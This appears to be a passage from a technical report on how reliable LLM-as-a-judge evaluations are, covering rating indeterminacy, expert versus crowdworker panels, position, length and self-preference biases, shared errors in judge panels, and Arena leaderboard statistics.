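These tests assume that each person has one verdict in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater considers several verdicts reasonable but the form accepts only one. The vote then doesn't show that the rater found the others acceptable too.

Suppose ten people must answer yes or no when asked whether a comment is toxic, and six say no and four say yes. The six may all be certain, or they may all think either answer is defensible. If people could tick every answer they considered reasonable, four would tick yes in the first case and all ten would in the second. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic needs to distinguish these cases, but the forced choices are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced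 choices can't reveal which answers people find reasonable unless there is an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" for raters who would accept both yes and no.

In a pairwise comparison, a "tie" vote can show that a rater would accept either answer, if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever either answer could reasonably win. Zheng and colleagues told their MT-bench raters to declare ties sparingly, so some votes for a winner may have come from people who would have accepted either answer.

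This affects judges because models and people with the same doubt may pick different answers. Guerdan and colleagues had eight models complete 11 rating tasks in both formats, ten times per item. They estimated how often a model that gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When three of the models rated the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from about 10 to 53 percent. Two judges could therefore find the same answers acceptable for an item and still get different agreement scores.

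A judge chosen for its agreement with people's forced choices can be a poor one. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. When Guerdan and colleagues compared the sets of answers that raters would accept, Mistral Small came first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30 percent worse than Mistral Small at reproducing people's decisions about which comments to filter out.

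The human half of that comparison is partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of values for how often people would have accepted a second answer, based on what they had measured in the models. The results therefore show that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but not how often this happens in practice. When few people were assumed to accept a second answer, comparing the full spread of votes instead of only the majority's choice led to a judge almost as good as the best one. When the assumed share was higher, asking people for both a forced choice and all the answers they would accept on just 100 items recovered most of the loss.

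### One judge, two panels

A held-out human baseline shows whether a judge can replace a member of one particular panel. Narayanan compared one judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers, and the results show how much the choice of panel can matter. Both panels rated four qualities of each of the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, a collection in which 16 systems summarised 100 news articles. The figures are correlations.

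| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so random noise doesn't explain the low correlations with their ratings. They seem to have been rating something else. Differences between the 16 systems accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article by more than chance, so they were responding partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Narayanan found that neither the length of the summary nor an overall impression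 spilling over into every rating explained the difference between the two groups.

This judge's correlation with human ratings is therefore either 0.55 or 0.04, depending on who did the rating. The choice of panel also affects whether bigger models appear to be better judges. Between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. Without a description of the raters, readers can't tell from an agreement figure whether a judge is good or whether a new one is better.

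The experts' ratings are more useful for ranking summarisation systems, because the crowdworkers' ratings barely distinguish between the systems, but none of this proves that the experts were right. Only the experts had a second round, in which they could see each other's scores. In the first round, they agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). The second round also inflates the held-out human baseline. On average, each expert's scores correlated with those of the other two at 0.76, well above the judge's 0.55, but the judge had not seen anyone's scores.

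Narayanan tested one dataset, one family of models and one style of prompt. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) extends the comparison to Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.5, which also agreed much more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance. On consistency, Gemma 3's alpha with the experts was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' alpha with the experts was −0.35. On fluency, however, both judges gave much lower scores than the experts did, and their alpha with the experts was negative.

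*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a similar result for text classification. Models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less.

For pairwise preferences, *Whose Gold?* (2026) found the opposite. It compared several judges with the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, and every judge agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority. One possible reason, which the paper did not test, is that developers often train open models on preferences collected from crowdworkers. A judge that agrees more with experts on summaries may still agree more with crowdworkers when it compares chatbot answers.

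## Experiments on the judges: new order, repeated runs, a second judge

An LLM judge's verdict should depend only on the answers. Researchers can check this without human votes by changing something that has no bearing on quality, such as which answer comes first, and counting how often the verdict changes. Judges are fairly consistent when the same comparison is repeated, but much less so when the order of the answers is swapped. Two judges often agree with each other more than either agrees with people, sometimes because they make the same mistakes.

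### Swapping the answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then evaluated every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent verdict | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

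The remaining few percent were badly formatted replies. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56 percent, which suggests that it had favoured the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position.

This is a hard test, because even people might be unable to tell apart two answers from the same model. When the two answers were identical, the judges always called a tie. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5 percent but made each judgment four times as expensive.

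Newer judges still give contradictory verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports them on 25 percent of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for Qwen3-4B and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench*, the study of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges changed 31 percent of their verdicts on average, and even the most stable one changed 24 percent.

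Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and asked four judges to choose between summaries of nearly equal length. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could not call a tie. A judge that picked the same position both times contradicted itself, because it had chosen a different summary each time. GPT-OSS-120b did this on as few as 24 percent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on as many as 53 percent. A judge choosing at random would do it on 50 percent.

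Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the lowest rates in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, the newest from early 2026, and checked 16 of them for consistency. The median judge changed 9 percent of its verdicts on MT-bench, where many pairs have one clearly better answer, and 17 percent on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-bench, probably because they could usually tell which answer was correct.

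The direction of the bias also varies. The 2023 judges mostly favoured the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found newer models leaning towards the second when they compared summaries. Among the pairs where Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position both times, it picked the second summary 794 times and the first once. GPT-4o-mini picked the second 273 times and the first 27 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, picking the second 68 times and the first 38 times.

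A judge's position bias can reverse when the prompt layout changes. Zarei and colleagues tested prompts with the article before the summaries and prompts with it after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary by 3.6 to 1 when the article came last and the first summary by 52 to 1 when the article came first. A correction that assumes a fixed preference for one position could therefore make the bias worse when the prompt changes.

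### Close pairs and the ranking

A judge that often changes its verdict when the two texts are swapped can still produce a good ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges decide which of two school texts was easier to understand. Teachers had already compared the 200 texts, and their votes gave each text a Bradley-Terry rating. The table shows how often five of the judges picked the same text in both orders, and how well each judge's ranking correlated with the teachers'.

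| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest-apart quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory verdicts on nearly four in five pairs, yet its ranking was about as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. Contradictory verdicts on a pair cancel out, and the consistent verdicts, mostly on pairs of texts that differed greatly in difficulty, were enough to put the texts roughly in order.

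Close pairs matter so little here because either verdict fits the ratings about equally well. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two texts differ in strength by Δ on the natural log scale, the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by |Δ|, so a verdict for the weaker text is strong evidence of a mistake only when Δ is large. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the furthest-apart pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which could be due to chance with so few data points.

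Brocai and Becker also found that the bias can reverse from one set of texts to another. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it had picked the first text 97 percent of the time in the school texts and 3 percent of the time in a collection of student essays.

Their result is reassuring for ranking a wide range of texts or models, but less so for comparing two strong models, where most pairs may be close and there are few easy ones to show which model ranks higher.

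### Handling contradictory verdicts

The usual remedy for position bias is still to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does too. This is cautious, but it discards any weak preference the judge had. The alternative is to show each pair once, in random order. Over many comparisons, the bias then favours both models equally, though any single verdict may still depend on the order.

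Other methods use the judge's confidence. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each, and most evaluations keep only the likelier letter. Suppose a judge gives the new model's answer a 90 percent chance of being better when it comes first and a 40 percent chance when it comes second. The judge picks a different answer in each order, which usually counts as a tie. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 65 percent, a modest preference for the new model.

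*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these approaches on pairs with a known preferred answer, giving half credit for a tie. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before choosing, averaging the probabilities raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 such pairs, from 68.9 to 74.2 percent. For GPT-4o the gain was only 0.2 points. A model that writes out its reasoning first tends to put almost all the probability on one verdict, so averaging changes little. Without the written reasoning, GPT-4o's probabilities were more spread out, and averaging added 0.8 points.

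Letting the judge call a tie also makes it more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and asked judges to consider the summaries one criterion at a time, contradictions fell by 44 to 65 percent in every combination of judge and layout. But this result measures only consistency, which doesn't make a judge useful by itself, since one that always answered "Equal" would never contradict itself.

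### Do judges prefer in circles?

A judge could give the same verdict in both orders for every pair of answers and still prefer J to K, K to L and L to J. With three answers and no ties, coin flips would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

Real judges produce far fewer cycles. The four models in the *Guardian* study give four trios of summaries per article, or 800 in all. Zarei and colleagues counted a trio as decided only if the judge named the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. In each combination of judge and layout, at most 1.7 percent of decided trios contained a cycle, and half of the combinations had none. But the least consistent judges left only 117 to 161 decided trios, and finding no cycles in 117 trios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 percent.

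Brocai and Becker found no cycles with their six judges. But in up to 29 percent of trios of texts, a judge treated the first text as equal to the second and the second as equal to the third, yet preferred the third to the first. This can be rational, because two differences that are each too small for a judge to detect can add up to one that it can detect.

So a single judge, on a single prompt, usually has a coherent ranking once the effect of order is gone.

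### Running the same comparison again

Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the text is. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the most likely next word, although its output can still vary slightly between runs.

Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times on the same comparisons at temperature 0. Average test-retest reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, was 0.94 on MT-bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. They also cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. People appear to be less consistent. In the study of chatbots' memory described earlier, they agreed with themselves 68 percent of the time.

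High repeatability does not show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 in the study. Its share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 points away from one half.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compares how repeatable judges' scores are with how well they match human ratings. GPT-2, an old and very small model, wrote 300 responses to questions on facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Two judges small enough to run on a local computer scored each response three times from 0 to 100, and nine people scored it once.

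| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The nine people agreed so closely that their average score had a reliability of 0.996, so a judge's correlation with it could in principle exceed 0.99. Disagreement among the raters therefore explains almost none of the shortfall. Both judges are small and old, so we can infer little about current models from their correlations, but they show that a judge can be highly repeatable and still inaccurate. Averaging several runs of such a judge wouldn't help much, since the runs are nearly identical.

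Changing the grading scale can alter a judge's scores more than a repeat run does. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Each model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.96 on moral choices but only 0.74 on open-ended MT-bench answers, where the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, scored 0.48.

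### Length, style and a judge's own writing

To test whether LLM judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list above the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9 percent.

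Outside such experiments, longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them may be reasonable. In the *Guardian* study, the longer of two first-draft summaries won about 74 percent of the comparisons with a winner. Zarei and colleagues then controlled the length by setting a target of a tenth of the article's length. They counted the words in each draft and told the model how far off it was until the summary came within 10 percent of the target. The repeated feedback was necessary because only 7 percent of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts and 60 percent of GPT-OSS-120b's were within that range.

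After this correction, the longer summary won 57 percent of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. The 17-point drop is an upper estimate of the bias, because some of the extra words in the first drafts may have improved them.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect on MT-bench. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for the first drafts in the *Guardian* study. They suggest the problem has shrunk since 2023, but note that they used only one prompt and one measure. The result is also hard to interpret because people often prefer longer answers too, so a judge that matched people well would normally show some correlation with length. The fairest measure of length bias would be how much more a judge favours long answers than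 people do.

Whether a style helps or hurts an answer can depend on which user's point of view the judge takes. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges compare answers to coding problems from the points of view of different users. If only one answer passed the tests, it won automatically. Otherwise, the judges decided on qualities such as clarity and tone. On the same benchmark prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B in 3 percent of comparisons judged from a beginner's point of view and 91 percent of those judged from an advanced developer's. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer, tutor-like answers.

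The prompt also affected the result. When a model rewrote the problems as a beginner might phrase them, GPT-5.1's win rate for that user rose from 3 to 77 percent. With neutral rewording, it was 6 percent. A win rate from an LLM judge therefore depends on which user the instructions describe, or on the judge's default assumptions about the reader if they describe none.

**Self-preference** is harder to test. A model that ranks its own answers first may be right, so researchers need another opinion of the same answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the evidence inconclusive. A better-controlled experiment would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style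 without changing its quality, which is difficult.

The *Guardian* study compared judges with each other instead. GPT-OSS-120b was both a summariser and a judge, and overall it judged its own summaries no more favourably than the other three judges did. This test would miss a bias that all four judges shared. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* avoids the problem by comparing search set-ups that all use GPT-5.1 to write the answers. If the judge, also GPT-5.1, favours its own writing, both sides benefit.

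### How often two judges agree

With three judges and human votes on the same Chatbot Arena conversations, Zheng and colleagues could also compare the judges with one another.

| Raters | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude-v1 | 66% | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 66% | 94% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 68% | 96% | 49% |
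| GPT-4 and a person | 64% | 87% | 63% |

GPT-4 agreed with Claude-v1 more often than with people, by eight percentage points when ties are excluded and by two when they are included. Verdicts that changed with the order of the answers count as ties.

More recent judges also agree with each other more often than with people. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested a system that writes supportive replies to people in distress. Leaving out ties, pairs of judges agreed on 82 to 91 percent of comparisons, while one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people on 74 percent (64 percent with ties). Some of the agreement between judges arose because one system won most of the comparisons in some matchups. In one matchup, GPT-4o-mini preferred the new system 98 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85 percent. With those win rates, the two judges would agree 83 percent of the time even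 if their verdicts on individual posts were unrelated.

In the coding comparisons by Itzhak and colleagues, judges agreed with each other 78 percent of the time (kappa 0.39). People and judges agreed 89 percent of the time on the original prompts, but people saw easier comparisons. The researchers had filtered these for length and kept only those on which at least two judges agreed.

Judges don't always agree with each other more than people do. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score 25 items from each of six benchmarks, and reported the reliability of each panel's average score. An average of 12 raters is naturally more reliable than an average of six, so the raw figures favour the people. If a panel of k raters has reliability R, the reliability of one rater is

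$$r = \frac{R}{k-(k-1)R}$$

The last two columns apply this formula to the scores on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Benchmark | 12 people | Six models | One person | One model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Moral choices | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Truthfulness | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MT-bench answers | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
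| Summaries | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Individual models agreed with each other more than individual people did on the first four benchmarks, but much less on chatbot answers and summaries. This is compatible with the 95 percent agreement on Chatbot Arena, because Li and colleagues' measure treats two models as disagreeing if one scores everything higher than the other, even if both would pick the same winner. Li and colleagues also included a weak judge, Mistral 7B, and didn't drop difficult items.

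### Shared judgment or shared mistakes

Two judges can agree with each other more than with people even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose that on every prompt, 87 percent of people prefer the same answer, and both judges always pick it. The judges then agree with each other 100 percent of the time and with individual people 87 percent of the time. The whole gap comes from disagreement among people.

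But the same figures would appear if people were unanimous and both judges were wrong on the same 13 percent of prompts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) lists several reasons to expect shared errors. Models learn from overlapping text, developers train them on similar human preferences and safety policies, and they pick up the same conventions of internet writing. If two judges have learned that confident, well-organised answers are usually better, both may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

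Agreement figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but questions with a known right answer can, because a judge that disagrees with the answer key is wrong rather than expressing a different taste.

In an early test of LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to 10 maths questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Asking it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation, then adding that solution to the grading prompt, reduced them to three.

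Norman and colleagues' results show how much judges had improved by April 2026. The table gives raw agreement with the human votes on MT-bench, excluding human ties, and with the answer key on JudgeBench, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Judge | MT-bench (human preference) | JudgeBench (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 92% |
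| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 65% |

From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 29 points, while agreement with people on MT-bench rose by less than two. Getting better at recognising correct answers did almost nothing for agreement with people. That is what we would expect if most of the remaining disagreements on MT-bench concern taste, or votes that nobody could predict. With the MT-bench ceiling somewhere between 81 and 89 percent, a judge at 85 percent has little room to improve. (The researchers turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those may do better in normal use.)

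Norman and colleagues are more pessimistic about the MT-bench figures because 85 percent agreement went with a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is one-third, as they assume, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65 percent agreement, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved in 2023 with ties included. Their kappa probably includes the human ties that their agreement figure leaves out.

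### What a panel of judges adds

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote removes many of them. Seventeen independent judges that are each right 70 percent of the time would produce a wrong majority only about 4 percent of the time. Shared mistakes survive the vote. When the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging k judges reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

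$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.5, 17 judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding more at the same ρ would never raise that number above two. Adding a judge with different weaknesses lowers ρ and can help more than adding several similar ones.

Ba and colleagues found that the majority of a real panel of 17 judges picked the wrong answer 23 percent of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. If the judges erred independently, each would have to be right only about 59 percent of the time to produce that error rate, so shared errors are a more natural explanation. On Chatbot Arena, a 17-judge majority disagreed with the human voter 34 percent of the time, but some of those disagreements must come from voters' individual tastes.

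A lopsided vote is therefore a poor guide to whether a panel is right. Ba and colleagues propose a risk score for individual verdicts, called Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), that requires no human labels. Each judge compares the two answers under the original instructions and, where possible, again with the answers swapped or the grading instructions changed. The method records the probability p that the judge gives to one of the answers and fits a model to its log-odds:

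$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \text{noise}$$

Here q is the panel's underlying preference on item i, a is how strongly judge j follows that preference, and b is the judge's general leaning. The term δ is the effect of changed condition c on all judges, and κ is its extra effect on judge j. The model then predicts each judge's verdict on an item from the other judges' verdicts, and the method looks for three warning signs:

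- The predicted preference is close to 50/50.
- Individual judges are uncertain, or their confidence doesn't match the prediction from the rest of the panel.
- Swapping the answers or changing the instructions shifts the probabilities.

The method converts each sign to a percentile z, between 0 and 1, by comparing the item with a reference set, and combines the three:

$$\text{SCUR} = 1-\left[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\right]^{1/3}$$

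An item at the 50th, 60th and 90th percentiles scores 0.73, above the plain average of 0.67, because the score gives extra weight to one strong warning sign. A developer could accept the low-risk verdicts and send the rest to people for review.

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong, all items | Majority wrong, lower-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 6% |
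| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 6 | 19% | 8% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² (mixed questions) | 5 | 21% | 16% |

SCUR did better than four simpler measures on every benchmark, though often not by much. On MMLU, for example, 6 percent of the lower-risk half was wrong with SCUR, compared with 8 percent with the best simpler measure. The last two benchmarks are also small, with 83 and 40 test items.

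The swaps and changed instructions can reveal a fragile consensus that a vote count would miss. But q measures the panel's preference, not whether the preferred answer is correct. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake under every version of the instructions, all three warning signs stay low and the verdict looks safe. Finding this error requires an answer key or human votes.

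## Live public voting between strong models

Arena is a public website where people compare chatbots on their own questions. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. By late November 2026, visitors had cast 9.24 million votes on text answers. The ratings based on those votes imply that the best model would win only 51 percent of its comparisons with the second-best and 55 percent of those with the fifteenth.

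### From vote to rating

On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after that don't affect the ratings, and that the site draws two new models after every vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove votes where an answer gives away which model wrote it and votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily.

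Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats. In a tenth of chats with a single model, the site brings in two randomly chosen models, and the user can pick one answer or skip. Arena drops the skips, so these votes contain no ties. Users favoured the answer on the left, and LLM judges have position biases too. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

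The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes. A tie counts as half a win (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*), as it does on SciArena and GenAI Arena.

Arena uses the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and a 70-point lead means a 60 percent win rate. The formula that Huang and colleagues print uses natural logarithms and, taken literally, would make a 70-point lead worth a 54 percent win rate, but Arena's margins of error match the chess scale. On the web development leaderboard that Arena (2026) published in February, the top model had 1,625 votes and a margin of error of 17 points. That many votes determine a win rate near 60 percent to within 2.4 percentage points, which is 17 points on the chess scale and 40 on the natural-logarithm scale.

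### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may reward an answer for being long or neatly laid out. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The adjustment adds these features to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = r_A - r_B + \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k})$$

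Here r is a model's rating (on the natural log scale), x measures each feature of its answer, and β is how strongly voters in general favour that feature. The fit estimates the ratings and the β values together. A model that wins mainly by writing longer answers loses rating points, because the β for length accounts for those wins.

When LMSYS first applied the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

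The adjustment can remove too much, because it can't separate votes for the extra information in a longer answer from votes for the length itself. It can also remove too little, because it leaves out tone, flattery and anything else that is hard to count. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default there again.

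That change implies that the text leaderboard includes the adjustment by default. If so, a win rate calculated from its ratings applies to two answers of similar length and formatting. A model's actual share of votes could be higher or lower.

### The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026

Arena (2026) published a leaderboard of 427 models on 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, with a rating of 1,527. The table shows how often it should beat some of the other models. The words in brackets show how much a model is set to reason before it answers.

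| Opponent | Place | Rating | Carbon's lead | Carbon's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 15 | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 1,458 | 69 | 60% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | – | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

Even the best chatbot on the site would be expected to lose to or tie with Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, in a substantial minority of comparisons.

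A seven-point lead is hard to detect. If the ratings depended only on direct comparisons between Carbon and Argon, shrinking the margin of error to the size of the lead would take about 9,500 votes. In practice, votes against other opponents also reduce the margin. On the leaderboard from four days earlier, Arena (2026) gave Carbon a lead of five points, and no model that appeared in both top-15 lists with the same settings had moved by more than one point. But more than 99 percent of the votes were the same on both dates, so we can infer little about the margin of error from this stability.

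Arena shows the uncertainty in its rankings by publishing a rank spread, the best and worst place a model could have given all the models' margins of error. On the February web development leaderboard, for example, the sixth-place model had a rating of 1,449, plus or minus 16, and a rank spread from fourth to eleventh.

Newer models don't necessarily have higher text ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February 2026, was rated 1,503 on its High setting. Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2, which entered the top 15 that week, was rated 1,502.

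### A wider spread in web development

On another part of the site, models build a web page or application and the user votes on the result. On the 4 December leaderboard for single-page projects, Arena (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first with 1,854 points and Gemini 4 Carbon tenth with 1,747. The 107-point gap corresponds to a 65 percent win rate, compared with 54 percent between first and tenth place for text. In February, the gap between first and tenth place in web development was also wide, at 125 points, which corresponds to a 67 percent win rate.

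Comparing ranks across the two leaderboards can mislead, because the text leaderboard has more models with scores near the top. Comparing the same models on both is fairer.

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Carbon's lead, text | Expected win rate | Carbon's lead, web development | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 7 | 51% | 54 | 58% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 79 | 61% | 110 | 65% |
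| Granite 4.1 8B | 222 | 78% | 536 | 96% |

In each case, web development separates the models more. One likely reason is that any voter can see a dead button or a blank page, but may not notice a false statement in a chat answer without checking it. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the site shows users applications even when they contain errors.

Web development tasks are also bigger than text tasks. With Carbon, a typical task cost $3.08 in web development and $0.05 in text. A project with many steps gives the weaker model more chances to fail. Arena's figures don't show how much of the wider spread comes from visible errors and how much from longer tasks.

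### Why the leading models bunch together

Many everyday prompts are easy for all the leading models. If someone asks for a packing list or a polite email, every answer is likely to be good, so the vote depends on length, tone or taste. This would also help explain why, in the Arena team's analysis, voters often disagreed with the LLM judges even when all twelve judges gave the same verdict.

If easy prompts cause the bunching, harder prompts should spread the models out. Arena Expert, a separate leaderboard launched in November 2025, uses the 5.5 percent of prompts that require the most specialised reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared ratings on these prompts with ratings on general prompts for 139 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was five points behind Grok 4.1 on general prompts, which gives it an expected win rate of 49 percent. On expert prompts it was 105 points ahead, which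 raises its expected win rate to 65 percent.

That pair is an extreme example, because Opus 4.5 gained more from the switch to expert prompts than any other model. The median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason before answering and a loss of 9 points for models that don't. That 24-point difference corresponds to only about three percentage points of win rate. Expert ratings are also based on far fewer votes, so some of their extra spread is noise, though noise probably doesn't explain a swing of 110 points.

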